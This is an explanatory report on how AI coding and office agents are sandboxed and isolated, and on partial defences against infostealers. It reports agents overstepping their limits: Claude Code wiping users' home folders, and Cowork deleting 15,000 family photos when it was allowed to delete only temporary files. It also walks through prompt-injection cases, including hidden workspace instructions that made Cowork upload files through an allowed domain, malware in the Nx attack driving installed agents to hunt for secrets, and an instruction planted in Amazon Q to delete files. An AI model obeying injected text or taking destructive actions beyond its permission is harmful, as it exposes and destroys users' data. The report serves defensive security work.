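A proxy that works as designed can still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its list of allowed domains included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

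Anthropic's engineers now think it better to treat each entry on the list as permission to use every function the domain offers, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account. They had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. They fixed the flaw with a proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the session's own login token.

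The developer has the same problem with the service that hosts her project. If she allows its domain so the agent can upload code, a manipulated agent might upload her SSH key to someone else's project. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can make data theft possible. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't look inside encrypted traffic and relies on the site name the program supplies, so a hostile program may also be able to reach sites she hasn't allowed.

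### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Zed

All three products use similar technology, but a manipulated model would face different obstacles in each. The table shows the defaults for a developer on macOS or Linux. The Claude Code entries after the first row apply once the developer turns on the sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On from the start | No | Yes | Yes, since version 1.14 |
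| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Files almost anywhere | Most of the disk |
| What commands can change | The workspace and a temporary folder, except protected files | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected files | Open projects and a temporary folder, except git data |
| Network | No site until someone approves it | Off | Off until the user approves |
| What stays outside | Built-in file and web tools, hooks and local tool servers | Connectors to other services, tool servers and browser control | Other agent tools, language servers and the user's own terminal |
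| If the sandbox can't start or enforce the policy | Runs commands without it | Refuses on macOS; refuses unsupported policies on Linux | On Linux, may run commands without it and show a warning |

Zed's *Releases* (2026) dates the sandbox to August 2026. In the same month, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began opening in auto mode. If a developer on one of these plans accepts every default, therefore, only auto mode's classifier and the model's training protect her files from injected text, with no limit from the operating system. The classifier and training stop many attacks, but they would probably miss one like the February exercise.

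All three products let sandboxed commands read the SSH key unless she changes the settings, so the network limit has to stop the key from leaving the laptop. This default suits developers, whose tools read files from all over the disk, but it means that one careless network approval can expose every secret the commands can read. In Claude Code, she can turn on a setting that blocks commands from reading the home folder outside the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile that denies reads everywhere except the workspace and the few system folders that common tools need.

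A command sandbox also doesn't restrict tools that run outside it. In Claude Code, the sandbox's allowed domains don't apply to the web-fetching tool, and its file limits don't apply to the file tools. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, its sandbox covers the web-fetching tool but not the file-editing tool. A manipulated model needs only one tool that can read the key and one that can send it, so the developer has to check the whole set of tools before she relies on any of these limits.

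All three let the agent ask for exceptions. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the developer decides, and in auto mode the classifier does. If she has already approved that kind of command with a standing rule, Claude Code reruns it outside the sandbox without asking her. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired developer's approval, can let a command run outside the sandbox this way. They contrast this with the original version of Claude Cowork, which ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, where nothing outside could grant an exception.

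Network access has the same weakness. In auto mode, the model lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. A classifier that is poor at spotting a theft the user seems to have requested may also approve the destination. The developer can fix both weaknesses by turning off retries outside the sandbox and making the proxy refuse every site that isn't on her list. Claude Code's sandbox needs both changes to provide a limit that holds whatever the user or the model is trying to do, and even then it covers only shell commands.

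Strict settings are somewhat less convenient for her. Docker, which many developers use to run databases and other services, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic's remedy is to let chosen commands run outside it with the user's full access. Someone who adds an exception each time a tool breaks may end up with a sandbox that restricts very little.

### When the sandbox cannot start

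By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap is missing or the platform isn't supported, though one setting makes it exit at startup instead. Ubuntu 24.04 normally stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so a developer can install everything and still have no sandbox until she adds a system profile. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox at all. Zed may also run a command unsandboxed on Linux, and she could miss the warning because it appears in the command's output.

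Codex is stricter. On macOS it won't run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux and Windows it rejects policies that the available sandbox doesn't support. An optional reviewer model can decide on requests to leave the sandbox, and if the review crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Failing open at startup is less dangerous than failing open on a command an outsider wrote, because an outsider usually can't uninstall bubblewrap. The greater danger at startup is that the developer might still expect the sandbox to contain any damage, and so let the agent work unattended or approve commands without reading them. A tool advertised as containing a manipulated model should refuse to run commands when it can't do so, but a clear warning is enough for one advertised only as help with accidents.

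Zed refuses to run a command if it finds that a folder the user approved for the agent was replaced with a link before the sandbox opened it. Without this check, a link to the user's home folder would give the command access the user never meant to grant. The gap between approval and opening usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, so an accident would almost never fall inside it, but an attacker could keep trying. Zed's documentation says the sandbox doesn't assume a well-meaning but careless agent and aims to be "totally unbreakable" even for a motivated attacker who controls the project's files. Anthropic more cautiously describes its own sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

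### Files that run outside the sandbox later

Zed's promise covers what a command can do while it runs, but not project files that the agent changes and the developer later runs. Her editor may also run them automatically, because some editors execute project code to analyse it. OpenAI therefore advises Codex users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive.

Makers block some of the most direct routes. Inside the workspace, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the small programs that git runs automatically, the settings folders of two common editors, and Claude Code's own configuration files. Codex makes its own settings folder and git's data read-only. But makers can't protect build scripts and tests this way, because developers want agents to edit them.

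Exceptions can shorten the delay. If the developer lets a tool run outside Claude Code's sandbox and that tool acts on a file in the workspace, the model can write the file and then call the tool, without waiting for her to run anything. Anthropic recommends narrow exceptions for this reason.

Zed's engineers say that sandboxing alone can't close every such route. They suggest turning off editor features that run code from the project and reading the agent's changes before committing them. Reading the changes helps only if she does it before her editor or terminal runs the changed code. If the agent has edited the tests, she is safer letting it run them than running them herself, because its commands start inside the sandbox and hers don't.

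## The case for giving the agent its own account or machine

A process sandbox starts with everything the operator's account can do and removes some of it, so the agent keeps any access the sandbox's policy fails to block. People who hold the third view argue that if the danger comes from the account's permissions, the agent shouldn't run under that account at all. An agent with its own account or machine starts with very little access, and the operator has to grant whatever else it needs.

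### What changes when the shell belongs to someone else

Suppose the developer creates a second account on her laptop and starts Claude Code from there. Everything the agent runs then has the new account's user ID, so the kernel blocks it from reading her SSH key, which SSH normally requires to be readable only by her own account. The agent doesn't get the cloud token either, because the token is set in her own account's shell startup file. She does have to start a new login session for the second account, because some ways of switching accounts in a terminal keep the old environment variables, including the token.

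The kernel applies this check to every tool the agent has, including the file tools and local tool servers that Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic explains that running the whole program in a container or virtual machine has the same advantage.

Malicious packages also do less harm when the agent installs them, because their code runs as the agent and can't read her key. She doesn't get this protection when she installs the same packages from her own terminal.

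Separate accounts also make it easier to find out who did what. When the agent and operator share an account, the system's records don't show which of them deleted a folder. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes sessions in which Windows attributes everything the agent does to the agent's own identity.

### Four arrangements on the example laptop

The developer could separate the agent from her account in four ways. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs it and keeps it separate from the host.

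| | What separates agent and operator | What they still share | Setup | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | File permissions | The kernel, installed programs and files open to every account | Create the account and open the project to both | Her logins and personal settings |
| Container | A restricted view of the system | The kernel and any mounted folders | Build an image with the project's tools | Programs and files on the host |
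| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and a second kernel | The hardware and any mounted folders | Install and update a second operating system | The same, plus some memory and speed |
| Separate computer | Different hardware | Online accounts and perhaps a network | Buy or rent it and copy the project | Everything she leaves on the laptop |

A separate account is the cheapest of these options, but it protects her files only if their permissions keep the agent out. The backup drive needs particular care because exFAT, a common format for external drives, doesn't record which account owns a file. The agent may therefore be able to wipe the second copy of the photos even if it can't touch the first.

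With a container, she chooses which folders the agent sees and can leave out the photos. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks every destination not on a list. The weakness is that all containers share the host's kernel, as Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* points out. Unikraft sells an alternative to containers, but it is right about this. The makers of claude-sandbox exclude kernel attacks from their scope and leave it to the operator to keep the kernel patched.

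A careless setting is probably a greater danger to most developers than a kernel flaw. Some projects start their own containers during tests, so developers give the agent access to the socket that controls Docker on the host. Alderson warns in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that the agent can then start another container with full access to the host's files and network.

Alderson recommends throwaway virtual machines instead, because the agent can use Docker inside the virtual machine and never needs the host's copy. A fast computer can start a virtual machine from a saved snapshot in seconds. The developer still has to keep a second system up to date and decide how to move the project in and out of it.

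A separate computer can be a spare laptop or a rented machine. Microsoft sells cloud PCs for agents, and if an outsider takes over the agent, the machine they damage is one the customer can discard. Anthropic runs Claude Code sessions in virtual machines on its own servers. An agent running there can't use anything stored only on the user's own computer, which is a serious problem for someone who wants help sorting photos but a minor one for a project with a hosted copy.

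Neither a virtual machine nor a separate computer limits what the agent can do on other machines it can log in to. Alderson gives the example of a test database, where companies often give the test login far more permissions than it needs. If that login has administrator rights on the database, the agent may be able to run programs on the database's server.

An agent that can write to the operator's project folder can also affect her own account, because she may later run a script it has altered. This is easier to avoid with a virtual machine or a separate computer, provided she doesn't mount the project folder there. She then gets the agent's changes through the hosting service, where she can read them first, and she can run the tests on the agent's machine.

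The extra work lets her supervise the agent less. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic tells users to run it only where the whole program is isolated.

### How Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because it doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often tell what a command will do before they approve it, but Cowork is for general office work. An approval prompt offers little protection to someone who can't understand the command, so the engineers wanted a limit that is always on.

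The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which had its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. Cowork mounted only the folder the user had selected and the folder that holds Claude's settings, so nothing else on the host was visible to the agent. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. For each session, the virtual machine received a token with reduced powers, and cancelling that token would not affect the user's own login.

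Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Read-only would suit the photos on the example laptop, because an agent that could write but not delete could presumably still overwrite a photo with a bad edit.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable. Before the move, if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. The code that Claude writes and runs stayed inside, under the same file and network controls, and Anthropic's engineers judge that the move reduced security only slightly. But the first design had the advantage that nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, and users now depend more on Anthropic having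 written the loop well.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and could break when it was updated, and some needed to reach programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install. A manipulated model can act on the host through whatever functions these servers offer, so each added server weakens the separation between the model and the host.

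Isolation also hid the agent from security teams. Companies that considered Cowork asked why their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine kept that software out along with everything else. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. Antivirus software on a personal laptop presumably couldn't monitor the agent either.

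### Files that left through an approved domain

This design did not prevent the theft through Anthropic's own servers, in which hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The attack did not break the virtual machine's isolation, and the user's credentials stayed in the keychain. The attacker didn't need the credentials because the files were in the workspace, a folder the user had mounted so that Claude could read it.

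Allowing a domain permits every function it offers, so an operator should first consider what a stranger with his own account there could do. He may be able to do very little on a site that only serves documentation, but through a mail provider or a code host he could receive anything the agent can read.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that checks for the session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made the check because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere for the agent.

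Anthropic's engineers draw a second lesson from the incident. The hypervisor, which many attackers have tested over the years, held up, while the allowlist proxy the engineers had written themselves failed. This favours established tools over home-made ones, but even with a good hypervisor, someone still has to decide which domains to allow.

### Agent accounts in Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a preview feature called agent workspace, built for agents such as Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a person's programs. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent gets its own account and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in their own. Microsoft says this is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

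The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the computer. An agent can then request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In builds from December 2025, Windows prompts the user before sharing them, and the user can choose to allow each agent access always, never or only after a prompt.

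On the example laptop, this would protect the SSH key, which is normally outside the six folders. The photos are probably in Pictures, and the settings Microsoft describes cover all six folders together, so if the developer lets an agent tidy her Documents folder, she also lets it change the photos.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the agent's workspace rests on recognised security boundaries that the company "will defend in accordance with our longstanding security servicing criteria", which are its rules for deciding what to patch. Few makers of agent tools promise this. If an agent got from its account into files the user hadn't shared, Microsoft would have a defect to fix. The promise doesn't cover what an agent does with the folders the user has shared.

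Agent workspace was still a preview in June 2026. That month Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. Developers use MXC to declare what an agent may access, and the operating system enforces those limits. Its two main kinds of isolation on Windows are process isolation, which confines a program within the user's own session, and session isolation, which runs the agent under a different account. At the time, session isolation was experimental and needed a test build of Windows, and Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

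MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*). Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw support it, and Claude Code is due to follow. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, stresses that the agent can't control the policy, so it can't grant itself more access. Microsoft had yet to add support to its identity service for distinguishing an agent's activity from its user's.

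The release did less for separate accounts than the publicity might suggest. The technical notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* list process isolation as the default on Windows and session isolation as an alternative, so a developer who accepts the default gets a process sandbox in her own session. According to the notes, Microsoft removed its warning about security boundaries the day before the release without changing the underlying sandboxes. The notes still describe MXC as a guardrail against accidents. That seems right for now, since withdrawing a warning is a weaker commitment than the one Microsoft made for agent workspace.

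### What the operator hands over

An assistant that answers someone's mail has to be able to read and send it. A manipulated model can misuse that mailbox equally well from a separate account, a virtual machine or a computer in another country. This is the most serious objection to the third view, because the more useful a personal agent is, the more access its operator has had to give it to her personal accounts and data.

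The makers of claude-sandbox accept the objection for their own tool. They take most credentials away from Claude, but they hand it the tokens for the code hosting service, because it can't upload code without them. No sandbox can distinguish a legitimate upload from a malicious one when both use the same token. They conclude that the operator has to limit the token itself, and recommend one that:

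- covers a single project;
- expires after 7 to 30 days;
- carries no administrator rights;
- can't change the project's automated build jobs, unless the task requires it.

Limiting the token to one project probably helps most. If the developer has 20 projects on the service, a leaked token then exposes one of them instead of all 20. A short life helps in fewer cases. A token that leaks at a random moment has on average half its life left, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and 3.5 days for a 7-day one. The shorter period helps if the token lies unnoticed in a log file until someone finds it, but an attacker who receives it straight from a manipulated model can use it within seconds.

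Even a narrow token gives access to the project the agent is working on, and the developer relies on the hosted copy as her backup. She can set the hosting service to reject uploads that overwrite the project's history. The service enforces that rule on its own servers, and a token without administrator rights can't turn it off.

The agent doesn't always need to hold the powerful token. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine keeps the user's GitHub token and gives the session more limited credentials. When a task involves no uploads, claude-sandbox can withhold the hosting tokens, so any attempt to upload fails.

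An agent's access to mail is harder to limit than its access to code. Read-only access stops the agent from sending or deleting messages, but it can still read the password reset links that arrive for many of the owner's other accounts. The operator can avoid this by giving the agent a separate mailbox and forwarding what it needs, but then has to do some of the sorting she wanted help with. Tokens therefore answer only part of the objection for this kind of assistant, because it can't do its job without some of the risk.

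### Which way the protection runs

All four arrangements protect the operator from the agent, but they aren't designed to protect the agent from someone who already controls the operator's account. One of Microsoft's principles for Windows agents is that nobody except the owner, not even an administrator, should have special access to an agent, but malware in the owner's account has the same access as the owner.

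File permissions between two ordinary accounts work in both directions, so malware in the developer's account can't directly open a file that only the agent's account may read. But she has to give the agent instructions and share a project with it, and the malware can do the same. It can put instructions for the agent in the shared folder, or start the agent with a request of its own. If the agent runs in a virtual machine on her laptop, the malware can usually change the files that store the virtual machine. A separate computer is no safer if she logs in to it with an SSH key from her home folder, because the malware can copy the key and log in too.

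## The case for partial defences against code already running as the user

Giving the agent its own account or machine does not protect against malware already running in the developer's account. People who hold the fourth view accept that no tool is guaranteed to stop such malware, but they think a maker can still prevent some losses. Attackers have limited time and skill, and many will settle for whatever is easy to take.

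The usual attacker of this kind uses an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, login cookies (small files that keep someone signed in to a website) and other secrets and sends them to a criminal. Criminals can buy infostealers ready-made and spread them widely, so they rarely study an individual victim. The developer's SSH key has no passphrase, so a criminal can use it as soon as an infostealer copies it. If she adds a passphrase, the copied file will be encrypted and the criminal will need the passphrase to use it. Malware could record the passphrase as she types it, but it would have to stay on the laptop until then, which gives antivirus software longer to find it.

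### Microsoft's servicing criteria

Windows contains many partial defences, and Microsoft says in advance which ones it intends to repair. Warfield, of Microsoft's Security Response Center, explained on the criteria's publication in 2018 that the company wanted researchers and customers to know what to expect when someone reports a flaw. For each report, Microsoft asks two questions:

1. Does the flaw defeat what a security boundary or security feature is meant to achieve?
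2. Is it severe enough to meet the bar for servicing, which means a security update or guidance?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to address the flaw in supported versions of Windows where that is commercially reasonable. If either is no, by default it will only consider a fix for a later version, though it can make exceptions.

The criteria list ten boundaries for Windows, each a "logical separation" between code and data with different levels of trust. They divide the remaining protections into those that have gaps by design and those that don't.

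| Class | What it offers | Examples | Does Microsoft intend to repair bypasses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security boundary | Separation between levels of trust | Between users, between virtual machines, between ordinary programs and the kernel | Yes, if severe enough |
| Security feature | Robust protection against a specific threat | BitLocker disk encryption, Secure Boot, Windows Hello sign-in | Yes, if severe enough |
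| Defence-in-depth feature | Extra protection that may have gaps by design | User Account Control, Controlled Folder Access | Not by default |

Microsoft does not promise to fix the last class because it considers a bypass no direct risk by itself. The attacker must also have found a flaw in a boundary or tricked someone into letting him in.

User Account Control asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. Controlled Folder Access is meant to stop potentially malicious programs from changing files in chosen folders. Microsoft doesn't pay bounties for ways around either. If the example laptop ran Windows, the developer could still reasonably turn on Controlled Folder Access for her photos, because it would stop some malware from deleting them, but she shouldn't rely on it enough to leave the backup drive plugged in.

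Using an everyday account without administrator rights probably protects her more than User Account Control does. If the account had those rights, malware could gain them by bypassing a consent prompt, and Microsoft doesn't promise to fix such bypasses. Because the account lacks them, malware would need the password she uses to install software, or a flaw in a boundary that Microsoft does promise to defend.

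The process boundary on the list is consistent with the same-user argument. Microsoft says that an unauthorised process can't read or alter another process's data, but Windows normally authorises a user's ordinary programs to open one another's processes. For this reason, the Edge team doesn't count its encryption of saved passwords as a hard boundary.

### Chrome's app-bound encryption

Chromium excludes local attackers from Chrome's threat model, but Chrome's developers built a defence against them. On Windows, Chrome used to encrypt cookies with a system service that protects them from other users but decrypts them for any program running as the same user. In July 2024, Google (2024) announced app-bound encryption, which ties the encrypted data to the program that created it.

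Chrome now encrypts cookies through a service that runs with system privileges. The service writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data, and when a program later requests decryption, the service checks that the program's identity matches. An infostealer with only the user's permissions therefore has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome to get the cookies, and antivirus software is more likely to detect either one.

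Google said the change would make theft harder and "far noisier", but didn't present it as a guarantee. It said companies would benefit most if their staff can't run downloaded files as administrator. The developer's everyday account has the same advantage.

Malware makers adapted quickly. SpyCloud, a company that recovers stolen data from criminals, saw the first evidence of a bypass on 12 September 2024, less than 45 days after the release. Later that month, BleepingComputer reported that several infostealer makers were advertising bypasses, and researchers confirmed that two of the products worked on the latest version of Chrome. The makers of Lumma, one of the two, told customers that their bypass didn't need administrator rights, and another group said its bypass had taken ten minutes to develop.

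Google replied that attackers had moved to techniques that are easier to observe, as it had expected. Elastic Security Labs, part of a company that sells detection software, examined bypasses in several infostealers. It also believes the encryption pushed malware makers into more openly malicious behaviour that is easier to catch, though it doesn't regard the encryption as a cure-all.

By early 2025, Chrome's engineers were trying the same protection on login tokens, according to *Q4 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025). *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) describes further work to hinder programs that read Chrome's memory, and the repair of a flaw in the encryption itself. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* describes a newer infostealer that still gets past the protection.

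We can't easily tell whether app-bound encryption reduced cookie theft. Google's statements about it describe a change in attackers' behaviour but give no figure for thefts prevented. The best outside evidence is SpyCloud's yearly count of stolen cookies, which fell by about half, from 17.3 billion in its previous report, according to TechRound, to 8.6 billion in its *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of credentials SpyCloud recovered from infostealer infections rose from 548 million to 642.4 million, which makes it less likely that cookies fell simply because fewer machines were infected. But SpyCloud counts what it recovers, which may differ from what criminals steal, and its totals aren't limited to Chrome on Windows, so the figures are consistent with a real benefit but don't establish one.

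Making malware noisier also helps only if something on the machine detects it. SpyCloud found that a notable portion of the 2025 infections were on machines with antivirus or similar tools installed. A company may have staff who investigate warnings, but the developer has to investigate them herself.

Another weakness of app-bound encryption is that a malware maker has to work out a bypass only once, and then every customer can use it on every victim. Google can force the maker to find a new bypass with each improvement, but the extra work per victim stays close to zero. A defence that makes the attacker do extra work on each machine should hold up better.

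### Malware that used installed agents

Developers install Nx, a set of tools for building software, about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it, according to the maintainers' account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. These versions stayed available for four hours. When a developer installed one, it searched the computer for secrets, tried to get AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded what it found to a public page in the victim's GitHub account.

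The cloud security company Wiz initially reported, in *s1ngularity* (2025), that the part of the attack that used AI agents had succeeded in hundreds of cases. Its later analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, shows that the agents added little. The attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, and investigators verified over 2,000 of those secrets. The malware's ordinary code took login tokens and environment variables directly. The agents were supposed to find other sensitive files, but the roughly 20,000 files leaked this way contained fewer than 100 working secrets.

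The agents' own guardrails account for some of these failures:

- Claude refused almost a quarter of the malware's requests. Gemini also refused some, but less often.
- Gemini's default limit to the workspace defeated almost a quarter of its runs.
- Some runs of Claude stopped because they needed an approval that the user hadn't given.

Many failures had more ordinary causes. About half of the victims had no such agent installed, and some of the others had run out of credit or had a broken login. Many of the searches that ran covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The agents helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases.

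These guardrails helped, but they protected only what the malware needed an agent to find. On the example laptop, the malware would have taken the cloud token from the environment even if the agent had refused every request. Wiz also points out that refusals aren't deterministic, so an attacker who is refused can try again.

In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, Wiz argues that the attackers would have done better to write and test ordinary code in advance, because calling an agent made the results less predictable and probably left a record with the AI company. The attackers may have hoped to evade detection, but Wiz suspects that they mainly liked the novelty.

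The article also describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Q, in which an attacker slipped an instruction into its editor extension telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon says the instruction didn't run successfully in any customer's environment, but Wiz notes that the attacker had got the command wrong, a mistake customers can't count on in future attacks.

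Both attacks date from the summer of 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. In a similar attack today, an agent might give more useful help or might be more likely to refuse, so the proportions from Nx are a poor guide to future attacks.

### Malware that collected agents' credentials

An infostealer can take useful data from an agent without running it. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, found malware that had copied an OpenClaw user's settings and stored state. The Hacker News (2026) reported the case in February and quoted the company's chief technology officer, who thought the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018.

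The stolen files included the access token for the victim's gateway and the private key, stored in an ordinary file, that identified the device to OpenClaw. If the gateway accepts connections from the internet, an attacker could use the token to connect to it. The malware also took the agent's memory files, and changing a password can't make their contents private again. Hudson Rock expects them to include private messages, calendar events and a log of the user's daily activities.

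This malware swept up files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and was not written specifically for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expects infostealer makers to add dedicated features for agents, as they have for Chrome.

In August 2026, Anthropic told some customers that general-purpose malware had stolen their Claude login sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that two-factor authentication didn't help because it protects the login, and the thieves copied the cookie that the site issues afterwards. Anthropic signed the customers out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It also warned them that signing out ends the stolen sessions but leaves the malware on the computer, where it can copy the next cookie.

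Stolen access to AI accounts now has its own market. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data, released on 2 August 2026, from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of session tokens that still worked. SpyCloud's 2026 report counted 6.2 million credentials and cookies for AI tools.

### What takes something from the attacker

A maker can test a partial defence by assuming that the attacker has read its source code. If OpenClaw's user had moved her files to a folder with a dull name, the sweep might have missed them, but a thief who knew the new location could still have taken them. Encrypting a token and leaving the decryption key in the next folder also relies on the attacker not knowing where to look. App-bound encryption does somewhat better, because knowing how it works doesn't let malware decrypt the cookies directly. But Chrome itself has to be able to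 read them, so malware that gets inside Chrome can too.

Keys held in hardware pass the test. Google's engineers now say there is "no reliable way to prevent cookie exfiltration using software alone", so they have changed what a stolen cookie is worth. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how this works:

1. When the user signs in to a site, Chrome asks the computer's security chip to create a pair of keys. The private key can't leave the chip.
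2. The site gives Chrome a login cookie that soon expires.
3. Before the site issues another, Chrome has to prove that it still has access to the private key.

A thief who copies the cookie to his own computer can use it only until it expires. After that, he has to act through the victim's machine, which works only while it is switched on and still has his malware on it. He has to do this for every victim, whereas getting past app-bound encryption doesn't take this extra work once someone has written a bypass.

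Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure. The protection reached Chrome users on Windows in April 2026, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says it has been on by default for Workspace customers on Windows since May. Other websites have to add support before it protects their users.

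The developer can protect her SSH key in a similar way. OpenSSH, the standard SSH program, supports keys that work only with a small plug-in device, which she normally has to touch for each login. Malware could still wait until she was logging in somewhere and try to trick her into touching the device for its own login, since many of these devices have no screen to show what she is approving.

Confirmation on a second device is stronger if that device displays the action. Nx's maintainers now have to approve every release with a second factor, according to Strumpflohner. If that factor is on a phone, malware on a maintainer's laptop can't publish a release by itself. It could still alter the code, and the maintainer might approve the release without noticing. The confirmation also has to come at the harmful step. Confirming every login on a phone would not have protected the accounts of Claude's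 customers, because the thieves took them over without logging in.

The most reliable way to protect a secret is to keep it off the machine. Nx no longer has a publishing token to steal, because the package registry now accepts releases from the project's own automated build, which proves its identity each time. Strumpflohner also advises developers to keep fewer secrets on their computers. The developer could remove the cloud token from her startup file and sign in for a temporary one when she needs it. Malware running while she has a temporary token could still copy it, but malware that searched her machine on another day would not find a cloud token.

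Moving everything into a password manager helps less than it might seem, because one stolen master password may open the whole collection. The data SpyCloud collected included 1.1 million master passwords.

Temporary tokens also limit the damage when the owner is slow to react. After the Nx attack, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the pages that displayed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Tokens that expired within a few hours would have stopped working long before then.

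None of these defences protects the photos, because malware in her account can delete them without needing a secret. For the photos, the equivalent of a hardware key is a backup drive kept unplugged, where the malware can't reach it.

### Whether weak defences do more harm than good

Critics object that partial defences take developers' effort away from real boundaries. Chrome's engineers were still repairing app-bound encryption more than a year after its release, and malware still gets past it. Google can keep this up, but the few volunteers behind a typical agent guard can't. Each weak defence also introduces its own faults. For instance, app-bound encryption doesn't work properly for people whose Chrome profiles move between computers.

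Critics of partial defences also object, like supporters of the narrowest scope, that users will trust a weak defence too much. Someone who hears that her browser encrypts its cookies may worry less about downloading a pirated game, and the infostealer that comes with it may be able to bypass the encryption.

Supporters of partial defences reply that a maker can offer protection without overstating it. Microsoft does this with User Account Control, and Google listed the ways around app-bound encryption the day it announced the feature. This answer is good for security researchers, who read about such limits, but weaker for ordinary users, who mostly don't and may learn what a feature does only from its name.

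A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to defences that hide secrets in software. These need constant maintenance because each new bypass works everywhere, and they encourage confidence that lasts only until the next bypass. A key in a security chip needs far less attention from the agent's maker, because the chip's manufacturer and the operating system's developer maintain most of the protection. If OpenClaw's device key had been created inside such a chip, the malware that Hudson Rock found couldn't have copied the key, although it would still have taken the memory files.

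## How often accidents and attacks happen, and what the guards stop

The four views disagree partly about which losses are common. A maker who expects mostly mistakes by the agent has reason to start with a list of destructive commands, while one who expects mostly injected text will want limits that the operating system enforces. Public reports describe several accidents in detail, and researchers have measured how often agents overstep and how often attacks succeed in tests. This evidence is much more useful for comparing guards than for predicting how often an operator will need one.

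### Accidents on the public record

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac after they asked it to clean up an old project. According to Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, Claude Code ran a command to force-delete three project folders but added `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the home folder, at the end. The user lost documents, family photos and the keychain that held their saved logins. They couldn't recover the files because the Mac's drive had already cleared the freed space. Docker doesn't say whether the user had turned off permission prompts. With prompts on, they would have had to notice those two extra characters to stop the deletion, in a command that otherwise did what they had asked.

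Docker describes two similar losses from that autumn. In October, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had started deleting files from the top level of his Ubuntu system, although he hadn't turned off the prompts. He lost every file his account owned, but the kernel protected the system files, which his account didn't own. In November, another user's agent tried to remove a folder that it had mistakenly named `~`, the shorthand for the home folder, and the shell interpreted the name as the real home folder.

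The 2026 case closest to the example laptop involved Claude Cowork. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using terminal commands that bypass the Trash. He got them back because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Cowork's virtual machine couldn't have prevented this, since the photos must have been in a folder he had shared with it.

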